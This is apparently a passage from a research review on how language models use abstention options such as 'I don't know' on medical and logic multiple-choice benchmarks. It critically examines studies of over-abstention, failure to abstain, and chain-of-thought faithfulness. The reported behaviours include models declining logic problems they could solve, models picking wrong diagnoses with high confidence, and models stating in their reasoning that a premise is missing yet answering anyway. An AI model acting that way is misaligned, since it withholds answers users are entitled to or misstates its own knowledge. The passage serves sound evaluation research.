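Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 MedQA questions. They then blanked out the part of the question behind one stated reasoning step at a time and asked again. The answer changed about 10 percent of the time. This tests whether the answer depends on that content, but not whether it depends on writing the step down, because the model produces new reasoning on each run. Some changes may also be ordinary variation between runs. For ChatGPT-5, blanking out content corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong, but there were only eight wrong answers.

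Xu and colleagues edited the reasoning but not the question. They cut the reasoning short, deleted or reordered steps, replaced a decisive word or inserted filler, then had 14 models continue to an answer. The median change in accuracy was about zero. They call such reasoning decorative, meaning that it doesn't determine the final answer letter. This is a weaker claim than calling it unfaithful, which would mean that it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Even the weaker claim is hard to prove this way, because a model can solve the problem again from the text of the question. Accuracy can also stay the same when some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

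A second test changed clinical details in the question. When "acute" mountain sickness became "chronic", Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about the acute form and chose the same drug. Across 11 open models, after 73 percent of such edits the model neither mentioned the new detail nor changed its answer. Two clinicians who reviewed a sample found that keeping the answer was usually defensible. It is more worrying that the reasoning so rarely mentioned the new detail, although a model could take a detail into account without repeating it.

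An experimenter can test whether a passage of reasoning affects the answer by sampling many final answers from just before it and just after it. Ri and colleagues did this at passages where the reasoning appeared to switch between refusing and complying, with 100 responses on each side. In about 74 percent of these cases, at least 95 percent of the responses sampled before the passage already agreed, so the answer was mostly settled by then. If the answers shift, the passage affected the answer at that point, but Zhou and colleagues' test with a misleading sentence shows that later reasoning can undo such an effect.

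Another way to test reasoning is to give it to a different model. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) swapped written reasoning between three training stages of Olmo-3-7B on addition problems. All three were more accurate with the final stage's reasoning than with reasoning from the earlier stages. The final stage's text therefore contained something other versions of the model could use, though this doesn't prove that the final stage itself relied on it.

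## Adding an abstention option to questions that have a correct answer listed

Adding "I don't know" to a medical question shouldn't change how a model compares the diagnoses. Choice theory has two standards for this. Luce's choice rule, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce formulated in 1959, requires a new option to leave the ratio between any two existing options' probabilities unchanged, so it takes probability from each existing option in proportion to that option's share. Regularity is weaker and requires only that a new option never raise the probability of an existing one.

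The table applies both standards to the man with painful urination, supposing that "I don't know" takes 20 percent.

| | Chlamydia | Syphilis | Lupus | Tuberculosis | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the option is added | 60 | 30 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Luce's rule holds | 48 | 24 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Only regularity holds | 42 | 30 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Neither holds | 40 | 34 | 3 | 3 | 20 |

In the last row, the chance to abstain has made a wrong diagnosis more likely.

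The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities obeys Luce's rule, as *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) notes, but only if the existing options keep their scores. Those scores can change because a language model computes them from the whole prompt, including the new option. *Prism-1* (2026) found that adding one irrelevant option moved 2 to 10 percentage points of probability among the existing options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models' choices between investment portfolios against six axioms, and the models did worst on this one.

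People break Luce's rule too. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) cites the classic case of a traveller who is equally likely to choose a car or a red bus. If a blue bus that differs only in colour is added, the rule gives each option a one-third chance, but a sensible traveller would still take the car half the time.

An abstention option is useful only if it replaces a larger share of a model's wrong answers than of its right ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then abstains on ten of them when given the option. If it had answered eight of those ten correctly and two incorrectly, it is left with 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones, and its accuracy on the questions it answers is still 80 percent.

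### Answers that move to another listed option

If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, then under both standards each answer should either stay the same or change to "I don't know".

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, asked four small models 400 questions each, first with four options and then with "I don't know" added. Of the 1,600 answers, 32 changed to "I don't know" and 439 to a different listed option. Half of the wrong answers changed, compared with 16 percent of the right ones.

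The new option may not have caused this apparently large violation of regularity. The researchers inserted "I don't know" at a random position, which changes the letters of the options after it, and small models often change their answers when options are reordered. Separating the two effects would require a control with the same shift in letters but no abstention option. Changed answers were still a useful warning sign. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal treated every changed answer as an abstention, wrong answers fell from 40 to 20 percent of the total, but 149 right answers were also lost.

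An older medical study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* (Avnat, Levy and colleagues, 2025), found that an abstention option had little effect on accuracy. It tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 100 numerical questions, such as how often a disease causes a symptom. Claude's accuracy was 64.3 percent with an "I do not know" option and 59.3 percent without it, while GPT-4's was 55.8 percent with the option and 53.3 percent without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. These accuracies exclude abstentions, so they should rise if a model abstains mainly on questions it would have answered wrongly. Six doctors and medical students scored 82.3 percent on the questions they chose to answer and 78.2 percent when they also had to guess the rest.

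On a larger set of 22,000 numerical questions, Claude declined to answer 36 percent and GPT-4 under 4 percent. GPT-4 was right on 60 percent of the questions that both models answered and 51 percent of those that only Claude declined. Claude was therefore somewhat more likely to abstain on hard questions, but many of the questions it declined were no harder than the ones it answered.

### "Unknown" on logic problems and medical questions

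Losses are much larger on logic problems. Ling and colleagues asked three models to reason in writing and then answer, with and without "Unknown" among the choices. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |
| | GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9 | 23.2 | 69.4 |
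| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.5 | 54.1 | 38.6 |
| FOLIO | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.0 | 75.4 | 19.4 |
| | GPT-5.4-nano | 84.2 | 72.0 | 22.2 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 88.0 | 79.2 | 15.4 |
| MedQA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 94.2 | 92.6 | 0.6 |
| | GPT-5.4-nano | 82.8 | 79.9 | 2.5 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.1 | 94.3 | 1.0 |

On the two logic sets, accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 points and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5 percent of the time. On MedQA, accuracy fell by only 1.6 to 2.9 points. These figures may not apply to the public versions of the models, because a partner company provided access to the copies tested, and Ling and colleagues say those copies perform very differently from the public ones.

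The small MedQA losses are larger than the abstention rates. DeepSeek lost 1.6 points but abstained on only 0.6 percent of questions, so at least one point of the loss came from right answers that became wrong. This violates regularity, but one point is only five questions, so ordinary variation between runs could explain it.

Ling and colleagues call the effect abstention inflation. They apply the term to every abstention on a problem with a provable answer, including problems where the model would otherwise have guessed. Strictly, the term fits only questions that the model answers correctly when it has no abstention option.

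Relabelling the logic answers as A, B and C changed abstention rates by at most 6.3 points, so the lettered format does not explain the gap between logic and medicine. But the instructions also differed. The logic prompt asked whether a hypothesis was true, false or "undetermined" ("uncertain" for FOLIO), while the MedQA prompt only gained a fifth option. "Undetermined" is also a proper verdict in logic, and it is the correct answer to some problems in both logic datasets. A model that chooses it may have overlooked a proof and wrongly concluded that none exists, rather than declined to answer.

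The wording of the abstention option mattered little here, although it matters more when no listed answer is right. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" gave nearly the same abstention rates as "Unknown". Even the unrelated words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" changed the rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

Ling and colleagues' test doesn't establish their conclusion that the extra option triggers abstention regardless of its meaning. The instruction still listed "undetermined" as a possible verdict, and the random word, "Cerulean", was the only label left for it, so a model could reasonably infer what the word stood for. A better test would also remove "undetermined" from the instruction.

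### How much of the abstention is uncertainty?

When Ling and colleagues returned to the problems on which a model had chosen "Unknown" and made it pick true or false, it was right about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is the main evidence that the models knew more than they showed. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, the share it knows is 2 × 0.66 − 1, or 32 percent. By this estimate, about a third of the abstentions were abstention inflation in the strict sense.

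Even that estimate may be too high, because the follow-up message for the second attempt, besides shortening the list of options, told the model to pay more attention and said the problem could be solved. The main results allow a rough check without that message. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points while 34.5 percent of answers became "Unknown". If few answers switched between true and false, the models had originally been right on about 57 percent of the problems they later declined, which gives a known share of only 15 percent by the same formula. For GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, which had the highest abstention rate, even the second attempt was right only 52.5 percent of the time, no better than chance.

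The option also removed a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Averaged over the logic tests, right answers fell from 79 to 59 percent of the total and wrong answers from 21 to 6 percent. Accuracy on the problems that the models still answered rose from 79 to about 91 percent. The models gave 20 fewer right answers and 15 fewer wrong ones per 100 problems, and whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

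The models abstained more often when the proof had more steps, as one would expect if they were unsure. The correlation was moderate (0.32), and abstention could exceed 20 percent even on problems with one to three steps, so proof length explains only part of the abstention. The models chose "Unknown" on 85.1 percent of problems where it was correct, far more often than on the solvable ones.

When Ling and colleagues repeated the declined problems three times, the models abstained all three times on 66.1 percent of them. The figure would be 8.2 percent if every problem were equally likely to prompt an abstention. The difference rules out random noise as the main cause, but either a bias or uncertainty could explain it, because a model can be unsure about the same problems each time. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the abstention rate by at most 7.4 points, and moving "Unknown"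 to another position changed it by at most 4.1 points.

When asked why they had chosen "Unknown", the models gave missing information as the reason in 94.6 to 100 percent of cases, rather than being unable to solve the problem. But "Unknown" in a logic problem means that the information is insufficient, so this reason mostly restates the answer.

### Reasoning that stops early

Ling and colleagues argue that the models reach the right answer in their reasoning and that the last stages of computation then override it. To test this, they gave the written reasoning to a small classifier, which labeled it as supporting the conclusion, contradicting it or leaving it open. Adding "Unknown" as an option raised the classifier's error rate by 2.6 percentage points, from 34.4 to 37.0 percent, while the models' accuracy fell by 19.8 points.

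The evidence is much weaker for the problems that the models declined. The classifier found the right verdict in 40.6 percent of the reasoning texts for these problems and the opposite verdict in 37.4 percent. Of the texts that pointed to either verdict, 52 percent pointed to the right one, which is indistinguishable from chance, according to the paper's appendix. Without the abstention option, the reasoning for the same problems pointed to the right verdict 58 percent of the time, so the option seems to have made the reasoning slightly worse.

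In one of the paper's examples, an FLD problem, the model has to decide whether "Kendra is presidential", which follows from a chain of five facts. Without the "Unknown" option, GPT-5.4-nano worked through the chain and answered true. With the option, it found no fact that directly stated one of the links, didn't try to derive that link, and chose "Unknown". The option changed how far the model searched before it answered.

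In another example, the premises imply that Jack is human and therefore not a phone, so the claim that Jack is an iPhone is false. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned only that nothing required Jack to be an iPhone. That reasoning supports "Unknown", which the model chose when it was an option. When it wasn't, the model answered "false" and was marked correct. A two-option test can therefore mark a model correct even though it found no proof. For the same reason, 50 percent may be too low a baseline for the second attempts, since a model that answers "false" whenever it finds no proof will score higher than that if "false" is the correct answer to most of the declined problems.

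### Later layers, instruction tuning and model size

A logit lens applies a language model's final output step to an earlier layer, which gives a rough estimate of the token the model would output from that layer. Ling and colleagues used one on three versions of Olmo-3-7B that had to answer FLD problems in one word. They measured the odds of "UNKNOWN" against the other two answers, using prompts that did or didn't permit "UNKNOWN" as an answer. Permitting it raised the log odds, averaged over the last eight of 33 layers, by 4.7 in the base model (multiplying the odds by about 110), 13.9 in a version with supervised instruction tuning (about one million) and 0.63 in a version trained only by reinforcement learning on top of the base model (about two).

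The differences suggest that supervised instruction tuning makes a model much more likely to choose the abstention option, but they don't show that the model overrode a correct answer. Any newly permitted answer should become more likely near the output, and the test did not look for "true" or "false" in the middle layers. The researchers inferred that the answer was there, partly from the success of the second attempts.

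A comparison of four sizes of Gemma 4 suggests that instruction tuning contributes to abstention, at least in small models. The two smallest instruction-tuned versions abstained more than their base versions, and on FLD they gained 0.8 to 1.5 points of abstention for every point of accuracy. The gap largely closed in the models with 26 and 31 billion parameters, partly because larger base models abstained more than smaller ones.

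Ling and colleagues suggest that training rewards abstention equally on questions that nobody could answer and on questions that are merely hard for the model. They did not test this by changing the training data. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a Granite model, after abstention training, chose "I Don't Know" on a MedMCQA question about what a vaccine vial monitor indicates, although the correct option was listed. The paper presents this as a correct abstention because the question lacks context. The question is loosely worded, but under the dataset's answer key the model lost a mark by abstaining.

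Recent models show little sign of abstaining too much on medical exams. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) used MetaMedQA, a version of MedQA that includes "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer" as options. GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 94.6 percent of the questions that had a correct answer among the other options, so the abstention options can have lowered its accuracy on those questions by at most 5.4 points. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option without writing text, chose "I don't know" only 18 times in the whole test, and 17 of those were right. Abstaining too little was the bigger problem, since GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know" on only 8.6 percent of the questions for which it was the right answer.

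### MedAbstain and conformal prediction

An abstention option could also make a model less certain without changing its answer. To measure this, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) built the MedAbstain benchmark, described in *Knowing When to Abstain*. It uses 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private medical question bank. Each question has four variants: the original, one with an abstention option, one with a key fact deleted, and one with both changes. They used GPT-4.1-mini to pick the fact whose loss would most hinder a correct answer and to rewrite the question without it.

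The study measures uncertainty by conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers. The set should contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, here at least 90 percent of the time. The researchers first run the model on a calibration sample, 30 percent of the questions, and score each correct answer as 1 minus the probability that the model gave it. They then find the threshold *q* that 90 percent of these scores do not exceed. For a new question *x*, the set contains every option *y* that meets the same threshold:

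*C*(*x*) = {*y* : 1 − *p*(*y*) ≤ *q*}

Suppose *q* is 0.80, so an option needs a probability of at least 20 percent to enter the set. For the man with painful urination, the set contains chlamydia (60 percent) and syphilis (30 percent). A larger set means the model is less certain. The study also uses a second score, which adds an option's probability to those of all more likely options, so chlamydia would score 0.60 and syphilis 0.90.

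Machcha and colleagues conclude that an abstention option raises uncertainty far more than deleting a key fact does. The table gives average set sizes on MedQA, calculated with the first score, for seven of their models answering directly with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Original | Option added | Fact deleted | Both | Abstention rate, option added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.94 | 2.05 | 2.65 | 2.87 | 0 |
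| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.32 | 2.70 | 2.74 | 3.48 | 2.7 |
| Phi-4 | 2.06 | 2.50 | 2.71 | 3.48 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 2.54 | 2.95 | 3.08 | 3.72 | 0 |
| MedGemma-4B | 3.39 | 4.29 | 3.69 | 4.78 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.26 | 4.59 | 3.73 | 4.68 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.93 | 4.44 | 3.42 | 4.76 | 22.2 |

The conclusion does not hold for the first four models, which were the most accurate in this setting. Deleting a fact enlarged their sets more than adding the abstention option did. The conclusion holds for the other three models, but the measure is biased towards the option.

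### An extra label can enlarge the set by itself

If Luce's rule holds exactly for the chlamydia question, the probabilities become 48, 24, 4 and 4 percent, with 20 percent for "I don't know". If the correct answers in the calibration sample also lose a fifth of their probability, *q* rises to 0.84 and an option needs only 16 percent to enter the set. The set then grows from two options to three (chlamydia, syphilis and "I don't know"), although the relative probabilities of the diagnoses have not changed.

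In MedAbstain, adding an abstention option raised the average set size on MedQA from exactly 5.00 to exactly 6.00 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, using the CoT prompt and no worked examples. Their sets already contained every option, so the new label could only add one.

The abstention option alone can add at most one to the size of a set, which is enough to explain MedGemma's increase of 0.90. The sets of Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3-14B grew by more than one, so they must also have gained listed answers. These models often abstained, which left less probability for the correct answer. The method must still include that answer 90 percent of the time, so it lowers the probability that any option needs to be included. The larger sets therefore largely reflect the abstentions and are poor evidence that the models were less certain about the medicine.

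A fairer comparison would leave out the abstention option and rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1 before calibration. In the chlamydia example, this restores the probabilities to 60%, 30%, 5% and 5%, and the set returns to two options. Another control would add a plainly wrong diagnosis instead of an abstention option.

Accuracy is easier to interpret. With the option added, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on MedQA fell from 54.3 to 38.1 percent, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell only from 71.1 to 68.7 percent. GPT-4.1 nano fell from 54.0 to 41.0 percent with a recorded abstention rate of zero. The study may have failed to record abstentions by the GPT models, since all four have a rate of zero in every condition, even when key facts are missing. If the zero is correct, adding the option caused GPT-4.1 nano to replace right answers with wrong ones, which clearly violates regularity.

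Human reviewers judged abstention appropriate for 38 of 49 questions with a fact deleted, confirming that the deleted facts usually mattered. The Qwen models under review abstained on five of those 38 questions and two of the other 11.

### Did the models reason before they answered?

Machcha and colleagues report that CoT made little difference to accuracy or abstention, but their CoT condition probably did not let the models reason in writing, which would make it direct answering with an unusual instruction. The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, followed by a statement that the model only needed to output the option. The researchers also describe reading the probabilities from a single answer token.

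The CoT results also show signs of copying errors. On MedQA without worked examples, GPT-4.1's accuracy and both its set sizes are identical to four decimal places for the original and fact-deleted questions, so the apparent 13-point gain in its accuracy when the abstention option is added is unreliable.

A separate comparison of Qwen models with thinking mode on and off includes Qwen 2.5 models, which have no such mode. On the original AMBOSS questions, the accuracy and set size listed under "thinking" match the average of two direct-answering runs, one with worked examples and one without. This is true of all ten models for which the paper gives both runs, so the figures probably don't measure thinking.

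The MedQA test by Ling and colleagues is better evidence on CoT answering because its prompt allowed written reasoning before the final choice. The three models tested abstained on at most 2.5 percent of the questions.

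## Abstaining when every listed answer is wrong

When the correct option is missing from the list, abstaining is the only right choice. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions with CoT. The table gives their accuracy in percent and the loss in percentage points.

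| Model | Original question | Correct option replaced | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2 | 61.8 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 58.8 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |

The article's text and table disagree about which models had three of the losses, and only the table fits the accuracies. The confidence intervals also look wrong, because every limit is a multiple of 1/74, so they probably come from a set of 74 questions instead of 68. This doesn't matter for the large losses, but DeepSeek-R1's loss is a net change of only six questions, which would be significant under the exact McNemar test only if no answer went from wrong to right.

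Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a case should score the same on both versions, so a large drop suggests that it is matching familiar patterns. Consistent with this, the two reasoning models tested, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, dropped the least. But a model could reason well and still lose points by treating the question as asking for the best listed answer.

The clinician judged that "None of the other answers" was not clearly right on 32 questions, a third of the total. Similar studies that remove answers automatically will therefore mark some defensible choices as errors.

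### Questions the model can already answer

A model may pick a distractor because it didn't know the answer or because it failed to reject the list. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, separate the two. They used 1,118 ten-option maths questions from MMLU-Pro, filtered so that no second option was also right, and asked each one three times. For each model, they kept only the questions it had solved every time. They then removed the correct option, told the model to abstain if no listed option was valid, and set scores of 4 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

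Even so, Gemini 3 Flash picked a wrong option on 9.1 percent of the questions it could solve, GPT-5 on 10.2 percent, Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4 percent and GPT-4.1 nano on 45.5 percent. On a smaller set of general MMLU questions, the rate for GPT-5-mini was 42.2 percent, compared with 12.8 percent in maths. In maths a model can compute the answer and see that it isn't listed, which may explain part of the gap, but the two sets also differ in the number of options.

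The size of the penalty for a wrong answer made almost no difference to the six models in this comparison, whose rate of wrong choices changed by less than two percentage points. With 4 points for a right answer, a guess is worthwhile if it has more than an 11 percent chance of being right at a penalty of 0.5 points, 20 percent at 1 point and 33 percent at 2 points. A model that guessed only when the odds favored it should therefore abstain more as the penalty rises, unless its confidence lies outside that range.

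The wording of the instruction mattered much more. Gemini 3 Flash picked a wrong option 31.2 percent of the time when the prompt gave only the scoring rule. The rate was 32.5 percent when the prompt also told it to abstain if uncertain, and 9.1 percent when the prompt told it to abstain if no option was valid.

### Newer models on medical questions

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) ran the answer-removal test on three flagship models and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash, using 300 questions from MedQA and 200 from MedMCQA. The test replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers is correct". The table gives percentages.

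| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA, wrong choice after removal | MedMCQA accuracy | MedMCQA, wrong choice after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.3 | 15.7 | 82.0 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0 | 14.3 | 90.0 | 40.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 92.0 | 9.3 | 86.5 | 30.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.3 | 7.7 | 87.5 | 25.0 |

These models do far better on MedQA than most of those Bedi and colleagues tested. The prompt helped them by pointing out that one option said the correct answer was not listed and telling the model to select it if appropriate. Afrasyab calls this close to a best case. Five repeats of 50 of the MedQA questions gave standard deviations of one or two points, so sampling noise is a minor worry. Afrasyab wrote the paper alone and founded the company that paid for it, but a program scored these answers by matching letters, which leaves little room for judgement.

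No clinician screened these questions. The four models chose "None of the other answers is correct" on 84 to 92 percent of the MedQA questions, although Bedi's clinician accepted only 68 percent of a similar sample. Either that clinician was strict, or models given the hint sometimes choose this option even when a listed answer is acceptable. Similarly, the higher error rates on MedMCQA could mean that the models are worse at rejecting wrong answers there, or that more of its questions have a second acceptable answer.

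### When the question lacks a fact

Reasoning models did best when the answer was missing from the list, but they do worse when the question leaves out a fact needed to answer it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, most of which require free-text answers. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. A response counts as abstaining if it expresses uncertainty, asks for the missing fact or points out the problem. Llama 3.1 8B judged the responses and matched human labels 88 percent of the time.

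Two reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average than the instruction-tuned models they were built from, and were worse at abstaining even on maths and science questions. Giving one of them, s1.1, more tokens to reason raised its accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention unchanged or lowered it. Often the reasoning included expressions of doubt but the final answer was still definite. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on abstention.

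These results don't contradict those of Bedi and colleagues. Working through a problem can show that the right answer isn't on the list. But if the question is incomplete, a model can keep working only by inventing the missing fact, and training that rewards a definite final answer may encourage that.

Later work suggests that such models often detect the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models recognize internally whether a question is solvable but fail to act on it. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) found that Qwen3-4B still answered more than 40% of the time after stating in its reasoning that a premise was missing.

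Two remedies made Qwen3-4B abstain more often on unanswerable questions in a test of 744 questions, some taken from AbstentionBench. Without either remedy, it abstained on 47.0 percent of the unanswerable ones. Adding two sentences to the prompt, telling it to answer if the question was answerable and otherwise to abstain, raised this to 74.8 percent. The other remedy trained the model to respond without those sentences as it had with them, using a single problem about the cost of a payphone call with the initial rate left out. After ten training steps, it abstained on 86.1 percent of the unanswerable questions, including ones about history and science. Training on the same problem with the initial rate restored brought no gain.

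The improvement came with a small drop in accuracy on answerable questions, from 90.6 to 87.1 percent, and mistaken abstentions on them rose from zero to 3.2 percent. One example could hardly have taught the model to recognise missing premises in graduate-level science, so it must already have had most of that ability.

### Abstention rates in CLEAR

CLEAR covers more medical questions than any of these tests. In every dataset, most of the 17 models chose "None of the above" much less often than they chose the correct answer when it was available. On JAMA cases with three distractors and direct answering, Guo and colleagues found that models chose the correct answer an average of 52.5 percent of the time when it was listed and abstained an average of 26.0 percent of the time when it was not. Random guessing among the four options would produce a 25 percent abstention rate.

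The average is also near the guessing level for shorter lists, at 55.8 percent with one distractor (guessing gives 50) and 36.8 percent with two (guessing gives 33). Abstention rates vary widely between models. GPT-5.2 abstained on 50.7 percent of the JAMA cases with three distractors, the highest rate of any model, although the paper's discussion says it had the lowest. Gemma 3 models abstained on 7 to 22 percent.

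Plausible distractors are a simpler explanation for rates below chance than the active aversion to abstaining that Guo and colleagues infer. The distractors in these cases are plausible diagnoses or treatments, and a model that mistakes one of them for the right answer will choose it instead of abstaining. If this happens often enough, the model will choose "None of the above" less than 25 percent of the time. Tests on models that read images support this explanation. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that performance collapsed when "None of the above" became the right choice, but two models chose it almost every time in an easy set of dog pictures, where the distractors came from unrelated domains.

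Longer lists also make abstaining harder simply because the model has to reject every distractor. As the list grew from one distractor to three, GPT-5.2's accuracy on JAMA cases fell from 90.0 to 78.5 percent, and its abstention rate fell from 83.8 to 50.7 percent. If the model had the same independent 16.2 percent chance of accepting each distractor, its abstention rate with three would be 0.838³, or 59 percent. This would account for about three-quarters of the drop in abstention.

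### Does the humility deficit grow with scale?

Guo and colleagues conclude that the humility deficit, accuracy minus the abstention rate, worsens as models get larger. Their figures support this for only some model families. The table gives the deficit in percentage points for direct answering with three distractors and "None of the above". Values in each cell run from the smallest model to the largest, or from the older OpenAI model to the newer one.

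| Models (billions of parameters) | JAMA cases | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4, 12, 27) | 23, 32, 33, 39 | 23, 35, 37, 45 | 21, 32, 32, 40 |
| Llama 3 (1, 8, 70) | 0, 10, 36 | 8, −16, 38 | 23, 12, 52 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 3, 7, 72) | 26, 14, 32, 40 | 29, 5, 26, 40 | 27, 25, 30, 31 |
| Qwen 3 (4, 8, 14, 32) | 26, 23, 23, 26 | 23, 17, 23, 23 | 32, 9, 8, 16 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | 39, 28 | 29, 18 | 41, 33 |

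In Gemma 3, the deficit grows or holds steady with each increase in model size. The largest Llama and Qwen 2.5 models also have the largest deficits in their families on all three datasets, though the smaller models follow no clear order. In Qwen 3, the deficit is flat across sizes on JAMA cases and MedQA, but the smallest model has by far the largest deficit on MedMCQA. GPT-5.2 has a smaller deficit than GPT-4o on every dataset. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these two models, so the difference between generations is not necessarily an effect of scale.

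The negative deficit is for Llama 3.1 8B, which abstained on 78.2 percent of MedQA questions and answered only 62.1 percent correctly. This contradicts the paper's statement that every model does worse at abstaining than at answering. With CoT, the model's accuracy rose to 70.4 percent and its abstention rate fell to 53.0 percent, which changed the deficit from −16 to +17 points. Because only the prompt changed, the difference doesn't show that the model was less knowledgeable or less careful about medicine.

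Across the 17 models, chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting raised abstention by an average of 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on JAMA cases. Average accuracy rose by 0.6 points on MedMCQA and 0.7 on MedQA, and fell by 2.0 on JAMA cases. CoT therefore narrowed the average gap by which abstention trailed accuracy on all three datasets.

### What the measure omits

The deficit can grow even when a model abstains more often. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3, abstention on JAMA cases rose from 7.3 to 19.5 percent, but the deficit grew because accuracy rose faster, from 30.5 to 58.7 percent. A model that guesses at random has no deficit. Llama 3.2 1B has the smallest deficit on these cases, 0.4 points, because it scored about 24 percent on both tests.

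CLEAR also can't detect when a model abstains too often. A model that chose "None of the above" whenever it was listed would be useless to a doctor, but it would score 100 percent for abstention and lose no accuracy, because CLEAR never lists the correct answer together with an abstention option.

Machcha and colleagues added an abstention option but always kept the correct answer. The image study *Investigating Length Bias* tested such an option both with the correct answer present and with it removed. When the correct answer was present, adding "None of the above" lowered InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy on the CUB set of bird pictures from 61.4 to 55.7 percent. A medical test with both conditions could measure how often a model abstains when it should and when it shouldn't. Using only questions the model had reliably solved, as Kim and Jung did, would also separate failure to reject wrong answers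 from missing knowledge.

### "None of the above", "I don't know" and "I need assistance"

How often models abstained depended heavily on the wording of the abstention option. On JAMA cases with three distractors, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about 50 percent of the time, "I don't know" about 25 percent and "I need assistance" about 20 percent, while random guessing would give 25 percent. Averaged over all models, the three options ranked in the same order on each dataset. Even with a single distractor, models chose "I need assistance" only 36 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

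Guo and colleagues suggest that models abstain less often when the abstention option makes them sound less authoritative. "None of the above" is a firm rejection of the listed answers, while the other two options are admissions of weakness. The literal meanings also explain the order of abstention rates, since "I don't know" is false if the model could supply the missing answer.

Kim and Jung's results support the literal explanation. On questions that Gemini 3 Flash could reliably solve, telling it to abstain if it was uncertain had no benefit, presumably because it wasn't uncertain. The instruction to abstain if no option was valid did apply to these questions, and the model usually abstained when given it.

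*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It replaced the correct option in 500 MedMCQA questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38.2 percent of the time and GPT-5 only 19.2 percent. The paper interprets such rates as a failure to notice missing information. But the change removed only the correct option and left the facts about the patient in place, so a model that knew the answer still had all the information it needed. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o on the original questions, which may be why it chose the replacement option less often.

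GPT-5's reported confidence did give some sign that the correct answer was missing. It fell from an average of 81 percent on the original questions to 69 percent, while GPT-4o's fell only from 91 to 86 percent. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with at least 80 percent confidence on 18.6 percent of questions, compared with 42.8 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-5 therefore looks safer by this measure, although GPT-4o looks safer by abstention rate.

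A wrong diagnosis is still a worse choice than an inaccurate "I don't know", which does little harm. GPT-5.2 picked a distractor in about half of the JAMA cases when it could say "None of the above" and in about three-quarters when it could only say "I don't know". The literal meaning of "I don't know" may explain why the model avoided it, but a system that offers only that option would still get more wrong answers than one that offers "None of the above".

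### "I don't know" beside "None of the above"

CLEAR also offered both options at once. On average, incorrect selections fell when "I don't know" was added, although the abstract says that just including it increases them. The table gives the average choices of the 17 models in percent, with three distractors in both conditions. The figures for "None of the above" in the second condition are 100 minus the other two.

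| Dataset | Wrong answer, before | Wrong answer, after | "None of the above", before | "None of the above", after | "I don't know", after |
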